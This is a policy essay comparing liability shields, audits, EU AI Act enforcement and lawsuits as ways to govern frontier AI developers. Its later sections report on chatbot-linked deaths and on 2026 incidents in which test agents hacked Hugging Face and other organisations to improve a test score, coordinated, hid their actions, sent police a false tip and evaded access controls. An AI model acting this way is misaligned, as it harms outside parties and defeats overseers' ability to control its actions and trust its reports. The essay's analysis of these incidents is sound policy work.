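| Negligence, if a court would expect the precaution | $50 million | $0 | Yes |
| Shield | $0 | $0 | No |

The precaution is worth $25 million to society, so the shield would prevent a worthwhile investment. A careful regulator could order the precaution instead, but SB 3444 didn't create a regulator.

With a $1 billion threshold, the shield also covers disasters for which liability should work fairly well. A developer with $50 billion can pay for a $5 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a real incentive to prevent one. Judging by Shavell's model, liability adds much less for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so a shield limited to disasters of that size would sacrifice less deterrence, as long as a regulator set a good standard.

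A law can give developers some certainty without freeing them from liability. Under SB 1047, courts would consider the quality of a company's safety plan and whether the company followed it, but neither factor would settle the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues would treat compliance with official rules in much the same way. A careful developer would have a better chance of winning in court but would still have a reason to fix dangers the rules had missed.

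Supporters of a shield also want uniform rules, since developers release the same model nationwide. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. One state's shield would do little to help, because an Illinois statute wouldn't stop a victim in Texas from suing in a Texas court under Texas law. Only Congress could create a uniform shield, and some federal bills would override state AI laws.

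States can also make their rules more uniform by copying one another, without giving developers a liability shield. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are now similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid all of them.

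### What Illinois adopted instead

SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Legislators could still revive it before their term ends in January 2027.

Anthropic backed a competing Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have banned large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Their safety plans would also have had to be good enough to prevent such a risk if they worked as intended. The bill was much closer to prior regulation than Anthropic's 2024 proposal, when the company wanted the state not to regulate the contents of safety plans.

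SB 3261 would also have required developers to tell the attorney general within 15 days if a model deceived them to get around their controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would have been exempt. Developers could not be sued over such an incident unless it injured someone. The bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on February 18 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026), the same day as SB 3444.

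SB 315 became law instead. Legislators passed it on May 29, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* (2026), a week after SB 3444 stalled. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, and it takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that much of it follows the California and New York laws.

The Act's new requirement is a yearly audit. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor to check whether it is complying with the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so victims cannot sue over a violation of the Act itself. They can still bring ordinary negligence claims, which SB 3444 would have blocked.

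An audit could catch a developer that publishes an impressive plan and then ignores it. It is less likely to help if the developer follows a bad plan, since the auditor's job is to check compliance. The developer also hires the auditor, who may be lenient to keep the work. A state office could reduce that risk by assigning auditors to developers or by repeating some of their checks.

The audits could also give victims strong evidence of carelessness if a developer ignored an auditor's warning about a danger. The threat of damages would then give the developer a much larger financial incentive to act on the warning than a $3 million fine would. For the worst disasters, SB 3444 would have removed most of that incentive unless the victim could prove recklessness.

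### California's voluntary certificates

As first proposed, SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private organizations certify that an AI developer met good safety standards. A certified developer would have found it easier to defend itself in lawsuits by people its AI had injured.

The state senate voted 31 to 7 to pass the bill, by then called the Voluntary AI Standards Act, and sent it to the Assembly. Under the bill, independent panels of experts, academics and officials would write safety standards, then certify developers and monitor them. A new state commission would first have to approve the panels, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

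The bill's effect on developers' incentives depends on how much legal weight a certificate carries. If it carries none, developers would seek one mainly to reassure customers and insurers, and the least careful companies could choose not to apply. If it makes a lawsuit harder to win, more developers would want one, but victims would depend on the panel having done its job.

The original idea was still better than the Illinois shield, because someone other than the developer would have judged the developer's safety practices. It would also have let several groups of experts try different standards, which answers part of Anthropic's worry that a single agency might choose the wrong ones. But developers who can choose among panels have a reason to pick the most lenient one, which gives panels that want their business a reason to lower their standards. The state commission would then have to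 know enough about AI safety to recognize when a panel's standards were too low.

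## The European Union: a regulator for AI models and a dropped liability law

California, New York and Illinois mostly ask developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission, the EU's executive, to examine a developer's model, fine the company and take the model off the European market. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a law to help people sue over harm caused by AI, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

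### What the AI Act asks of developers

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to test it, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks from developing, selling or using the model, protect it against hackers, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

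The Act doesn't list the tests or say how small the risk has to be. A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail, and developers can follow it to show that they are complying with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. A company that doesn't follow the code has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Officials therefore have to be able to recognize a bad safety plan, as regulators do under Britain's rules for oil rigs.

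Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The AI Office's powers over them, which took effect on August 2, 2026, mostly apply once it suspects a problem. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how these powers build on one another. The Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and bring in independent experts. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict or withdraw the model.

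Even a withdrawal order applies only to the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model in other countries. Such an order also does nothing about a model that is dangerous while the company is still testing it.

### How large a fine can be

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, but it can be fined even if nobody was hurt. Refusing to hand over information or give access to a model can bring the same maximum fine as breaking a safety duty.

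Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so it could owe up to about $12.1 billion. That is far more than the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53, but only 1.2% of the damage from a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

A fine is financial exposure, just as liability is. The difference is that a company can owe it for breaking a rule, whether or not a disaster follows. Take the $200 million precaution against a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which would reduce the expected liability of the developer with $50 billion in assets by only $25 million. Suppose that the Act requires the precaution and the Commission would impose the maximum fine for skipping it. The table shows how likely the fine would have to be for the precaution to pay for itself, ignoring any savings on liability:

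| Developer's yearly turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine at which the precaution pays |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $600 million | 33% |
| $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 10% |
| $403 billion | $12.1 billion | 1.7% |

The threat would work even on executives who were certain no catastrophe would happen, as long as they thought an inspector might find out that a precaution was missing. But the Commission would have to know the precaution was missing and be able to show that the Act required it.

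The Commission also rarely imposes the maximum fine. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. That was less than 3% of the maximum. If the Commission imposed the same share of the maximum under the AI Act, Alphabet would owe a little over $300 million. The precaution would then save Alphabet money only if the chance of a fine were at least nearly two in three. Developers whose turnover is growing fast face an even weaker threat, because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover.

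An order to stop selling may worry companies more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single payment, much as a shutdown hurts a reactor owner.

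### The people who would judge the models

Weil expects regulators to know less than developers do. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, an AI policy nonprofit, has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

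Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Early recruits came from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. But tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience but spent much of his career on telecommunications policy and had no direct experience in AI safety.

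Low pay is a serious obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings offering $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Recruits must be EU citizens, and hiring takes so long that some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Transformer puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million (about $55 million), less than half of what the British institute started with. Even if the Office spent it all in one year, that would be about a tenth of the American nuclear regulator's budget for reactor safety.

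Outside experts make up for some of this. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can also warn the Office about a dangerous model, which allows the Office to start an evaluation. Having these experts available before an accident improves on the American response to the Macondo blowout. But Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models.

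For now the Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. The Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter, several policy groups, a few members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims such as those about computing power and test results, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

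Virkkunen conceded in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Her first point supports Weil, but her second weakens his argument for leaving safety to the companies. Developers may know much more than officials about how they built a model and still know little about what it does once it is running. A regulator can require developers to monitor their running models even if it has less expertise than they do.

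Like the agency that oversaw American offshore drilling, the Office has a mixed role, since it promotes the use of AI in Europe as well as policing it. Its motives are less of a concern, though, because most of the companies it supervises are American or Chinese, so European officials have less reason to protect their profits. The stronger pressure comes from the US government. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay "a very big price".

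### The first four months of enforcement

Just before the Office gained its powers, OpenAI said that during a test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its models had broken into three other organizations. The Commission was already talking to both developers on July 31, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Financial Express.

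Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

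OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers arrived on November 24, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (KultureGeek, 2026).

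In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine or ordered any company to withdraw a model.

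The Office acted within weeks of gaining its powers, without waiting for a victim to sue. But nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, it was still gathering information.

The Commission may also find that the Act doesn't cover what happened. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers think this exempts testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to do that. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that was already on sale when it broke out of a test than for one the developer had never released. If the lawyers are right, the Office would lack authority over a new model before its release, when it can already do damage.

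The public can do little to start a case. The Office's complaint form does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, although businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. Employees and contractors can report violations anonymously. Their reports may be one of the Office's best sources, because an employee may know about a test result that the company has not disclosed.

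### The liability law that the Commission dropped

Fines don't compensate people harmed by AI in Europe, who have to sue under the laws of their own country. Those laws usually require them to prove that someone was at fault. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have kept that requirement but made the evidence easier to obtain and causation easier to prove.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for choosing job applicants and some medical devices. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care.

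The directive would also have helped a victim of a model's dangerous advice when the developer had skipped a safety test but the victim couldn't prove that the test would have prevented the advice. The victim would still have had to prove that the developer had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, and that the advice caused the injury. But if the breach had probably influenced the advice, the court could have presumed that it did, unless the developer proved otherwise.

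This would have helped less with catastrophes. A victim who couldn't tell which model a terrorist had used would still have lost the case, and the rule on disclosure didn't cover general-purpose models as such. In a 2024 study for the European Parliament, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker recommended extending the proposal to these models.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. Technology companies and several governments had argued that the AI Act and a new product liability law were enough. The Commission was also trying to cut regulation to make European business more competitive. Axel Voss, the German member leading the Parliament's work on the directive, called the decision a strategic mistake and said the resulting legal uncertainty would benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups also objected.

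Voss had a point about uncertainty, since each country's courts will now decide how a victim can prove an AI developer's fault. But the directive would have only partly reduced the differences between countries, because it left the definition of fault to national law.

### What product liability law now covers

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers products first marketed after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The table compares it with the law that the Commission dropped:

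| Question | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove fault? | Yes | No, but the product must be defective |
| When must the company disclose evidence? | When a high-risk AI system may have caused the harm | When the claim is plausible, for any product |
| What can a court presume? | That the company's fault influenced what the AI did | That the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both |
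| Who can claim? | Anyone with a claim under national law, including companies | Individuals |
| Which losses count? | Those that national law covers | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. That is easier to prove than that a reasonable alternative design existed, which American courts usually require. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company proves otherwise.

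A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. A developer might therefore have to pay when someone misuses a poorly protected model, though courts have yet to decide how much protection people are entitled to expect from a model. The old law let countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries from the same defect at €70 million, but the new law removed that option.

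The directive still leaves large gaps. A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which might often be true of a new kind of AI failure. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. Companies can't claim, and individuals can't recover purely financial losses, so a cyberattack that shut down thousands of factories might lead to few claims. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive even if it had already applied in July. The directive also has no punitive damages for near misses. It doesn't require developers to buy insurance, so it can't make a company pay for a disaster larger than its assets.

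## AI break-ins and chatbot deaths: how companies, courts and Congress responded

American developers have no regulator with powers like those of the EU's AI Office, but families have been suing them since 2024 over deaths linked to chatbots. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. The companies changed their chatbots after the deaths and paused some of their work after the break-ins. Each time, lawsuits, bad publicity, official inquiries and proposed laws came close together, so it is hard to tell what made the companies act.

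### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the startup behind Character.AI. She also sued Google, which had hired the startup's founders and licensed its technology.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design. She also kept Google in the case, which mattered because Google could pay a large award and the startup might not have been able to. Shavell had suggested this kind of remedy for firms that can't pay the damages they owe.

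The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Because the companies kept the terms secret, other developers learned little about what a death might cost them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a survey of the lawsuits against the company. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage companies from keeping monitoring records like those cited in the complaint.

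Some of the newer plaintiffs never used the chatbot. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT failed to detect what the accused gunman was planning. James Gates says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. These cases matter more for catastrophes than *Raine* does because a court will have to decide when a developer must pay for harm a user does to someone else, as it would if victims of a biological weapon sued.

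### Which pressure changed the chatbots?

Both companies made changes soon after the lawsuits, but other things were happening too:

| Date | What the company did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced stricter filters for minors | Garcia sued the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI promised parental controls, then launched them four weeks later | The Raines had sued a week before the promise, and the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven chatbot companies before the launch |
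| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats | California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators had proposed banning them for minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | Several families had sued over the model, but OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day |

OpenAI's parental controls are the best evidence that a lawsuit worked, since the company promised them before the Federal Trade Commission had asked it anything. But newspapers told Adam Raine's story on the day his parents sued, so OpenAI may have been more worried about losing parents' trust than about paying damages. Without the lawsuit, though, the public would have seen much less of what the chatbot wrote to him.

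Character.AI's ban is better evidence for the influence of the other pressures. The company had been a defendant for a year before it imposed the ban, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. That explanation may be incomplete, because a company still being sued has good reason not to say that a lawsuit exposed a problem with its product.

A more recent case suggests that developers do consider who can make them pay damages. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users can't override the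 rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice is weaker.

One possible reason is that copyright owners can win large sums in court. American law lets them claim up to $150,000 for each work someone deliberately copies, without proving what they lost, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Another possible reason is that a strict rule on medical questions would take away a lot of useful advice. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to reproduce a whole novel, but OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would cause the same kind of loss.

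The changes have not stopped the lawsuits. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI launched its parental controls. His parents say that ChatGPT knew his age and that he had asked it about ending his life 23 days earlier, but that nobody warned them. In their lawsuit they seek damages and also a form of prior regulation, in which OpenAI would restrict children's access until someone independent has verified that ChatGPT is safe (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

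### What the agents broke into

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for data that would help them score better on the test, according to the complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

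The complaint says the agents stole credentials and got into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had also tried to hide what they had done (ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). By the end of July, OpenAI had found four other services its agents had breached. Later reports described a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers, and attacks on Australian government websites.

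After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its own tests and disclosed on July 30 that its models had entered the systems of three organizations since April, during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that code from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

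These incidents count against both sides of the debate. The developers are supposed to understand their models better than anyone, yet Anthropic took more than three months to disclose the earliest of its break-ins. No American official had found the problem before then.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face had a fairly good legal claim. California's anti-hacking law lets a computer's owner sue someone who knowingly accesses it without permission and recover damages, including the cost of investigating the break-in. The company would have had three years to file.

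Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defenses against such attacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). In early August Delangue said only that the talks were going well.

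He told CNN that cooperation mattered more than conflict, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court fight with the biggest AI developers. The Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) ("Hugging Face demanded $100 million from OpenAI after an AI attack") relays the interview. Shavell's warning that liability fails when nobody sues applies here too. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, but it was much smaller than OpenAI and worked in the same industry, and a lawsuit would have been expensive.

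Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that OpenAI's agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. It asked for a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, or causing its agents to access them, without permission. It did not ask for damages. CNBC reported that this seemed to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue AI systems. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

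LASST faces two obstacles. The first is that it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack and explain it to regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance of succeeding.

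Proving what OpenAI knew may be harder. A California law that took effect in 2026 stops a developer from arguing that its AI acted on its own, but OpenAI can still say that none of its employees knew the agents would attack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that employees knew or were willfully blind, partly on the grounds that the company turned off safeguards and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

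A court order would mostly tell OpenAI to obey a law that already applies to it, but a judge could then punish another break-in as contempt of court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. That would give one judge part of a regulator's job, without the staff to check how OpenAI runs its tests.

### How much harm was there to sue over?

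The Hugging Face attack is close to what Weil calls a near miss. The harm seems to have been small, but hundreds of agents escaped a test, worked together and tried to hide what they had done.

Weil's plan works only if a victim sues, and Hugging Face decided not to. Suppose it had sued, and the break-in had taken up a month of its whole staff's time. At $25,000 per person for 200 people, the loss would be $5 million. If a jury thought OpenAI's conduct had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, Weil's formula would set punitive damages at about $1 billion. That is 200 times the loss, the same ratio as in Weil's drug trial, so the usual limit of nine times the loss would again cut the award to 4.5% of that amount, or $45 million.

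Hugging Face would have had to lose about $111 million for the full $1 billion to fall within that limit. It requested computing power worth almost that much, but to help it deal with future attacks, not to recover money it had lost.

Hugging Face would have had one advantage over the patients in the drug trial, because potential harm to the plaintiff counts when courts assess punitive damages. If the agents could easily have done $500 million of damage to Hugging Face itself, punitive damages of $1 billion would be only twice the potential harm. But California's anti-hacking law allows punitive damages only for willful violations involving malice, fraud or oppression. OpenAI seems to have been careless at worst, unless LASST is right about what OpenAI's employees knew.

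The jury would also have had trouble with the 1-in-1,000 figure, because both sides could make reasonable arguments about the agents' behavior without producing a number. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this is very different from trying to hurt anyone. The other side could reply that agents that attack a company over a test score might do something worse for a bigger reward.

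The deaths linked to chatbots involve much more compensable harm than the break-ins. At $10 million a life, the 9-to-1 ratio would allow $90 million in punitive damages for one death. But most of those deaths provide less evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control. This is a problem for Weil's plan, because the incidents most informative about a catastrophe did the least damage that a court could measure.

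### Why the companies paused

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also worried that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might be extremely dangerous as a hacking tool. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models in late September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around the controls on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in tests.

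The companies said they were trying to get their models under control, and the dates fit that explanation better than they fit a response to lawsuits. LASST sued on September 29, after all these pauses had begun. OpenAI could see that someone might sue, but the most obvious plaintiff had said publicly in early August that it didn't want to sue.

OpenAI had another financial reason to be careful, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In August, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's handling of the attack would directly affect the opening share price. OpenAI hoped to be worth more than $1 trillion, so doubts about its safety that lowered the price by 1% would reduce its value by at least $10 billion. By comparison, the hypothetical Hugging Face lawsuit would have cost it $50 million, and the largest fine under California's SB 53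 is $1 million.

Investors can therefore put much more pressure on a developer than current law does. This supports the view that companies respond to their own financial exposure, though the exposure here didn't come from liability. But investors care about a catastrophe only as much as it would hurt the company, and they could lose patience with a pause that lets a rival get ahead.

Selling shares does create one strong form of liability. An American company that misstates an important fact in the official document for a share sale can owe its investors money even if the mistake was innocent. Anthropic, which was also preparing to sell shares, warned in its document that a federal investigation could bring significant costs and force it to redesign its models. Without this liability, a developer might have kept quiet about such a problem.

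The pauses show that developers can stop work quickly when they want to, without waiting for a court or an agency, but they may not do so again when they would lose more by stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to know this. On November 30, their leaders cited their own pauses while calling for tighter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). A careful company would lose less by stopping if the rules also bound its rivals.

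### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, began investigating AI developers in the summer. The news came out on September 30, a day after technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

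In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands, each about 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

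This gives the FTC the right to see OpenAI's records, which Hugging Face could only ask to see as a favor. The FTC can also sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is legally unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC therefore doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe is hard to describe as "likely", however bad the catastrophe would be.

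The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of recovering money for victims. It can usually get an order telling the company to change its behavior, and the penalties for breaking that order can be very large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an FTC order from 2012. If OpenAI or Anthropic were under an order requiring safer testing, it would have a much stronger financial reason to prevent another break-in than it had to prevent the first.

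The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also seems to favor liability. He suggested in September that if a developer instructs agents in a hacking test and they hack someone, the developer should be liable for the harm, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

The FTC's independence is less certain. Congress designed the agency to have five members, no more than three from one party. President Trump dismissed both Democrats in 2025, and by December 2026 only two members were left, both Republicans (National Law Review, *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee*, 2026). Ferguson belongs to a White House task force that Engadget describes as aimed more at helping American industry lead in AI than at regulating it.

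Anthropic has complained of the opposite problem, telling investors that it would probably continue to face more government scrutiny than other companies. Curi thinks the demand for its executives' testimony appears to support this. But OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, so the evidence of unfair treatment is weak. Still, an agency under the president's close control could go easy on companies he likes and harass those he doesn't. Stigler's theory concerns regulators who serve an industry, and it is less useful for understanding those who use their powers against particular firms for political reasons.

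State officials have also taken OpenAI to court. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further, and eight states sued it in October under their consumer protection laws. These cases have features of both liability and regulation, since a public official brings them and can ask for changes to a product, but a judge makes the decision.

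### Four federal plans

Congress had considered several ways of controlling frontier developers by the end of 2026, but had not passed any of the plans in this table:

| Plan | What would trigger it | Who would enforce it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, reported September 11 | A developer does not take reasonable care, or the government judges a model unsafe | The federal government | The government blocks the model's release, and the company can challenge this in court |
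| Senators' proposal of September 30 | Misuse of an advanced model | Prosecutors and people who sue | Criminal penalties and damages for makers and users |
| House draft of October 7 | An AI system harms someone | The person harmed | Damages, through an easier lawsuit |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The Commerce Department | A federal judge halts the model |

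The Senate draft comes closest to a licensing commission. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it, and Reuters learned of the terms from Senate aides and a lobbyist. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps (Reuters (2026), *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that government experts take part (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

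Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would review each company regularly and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding it. A judge could halt a model only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

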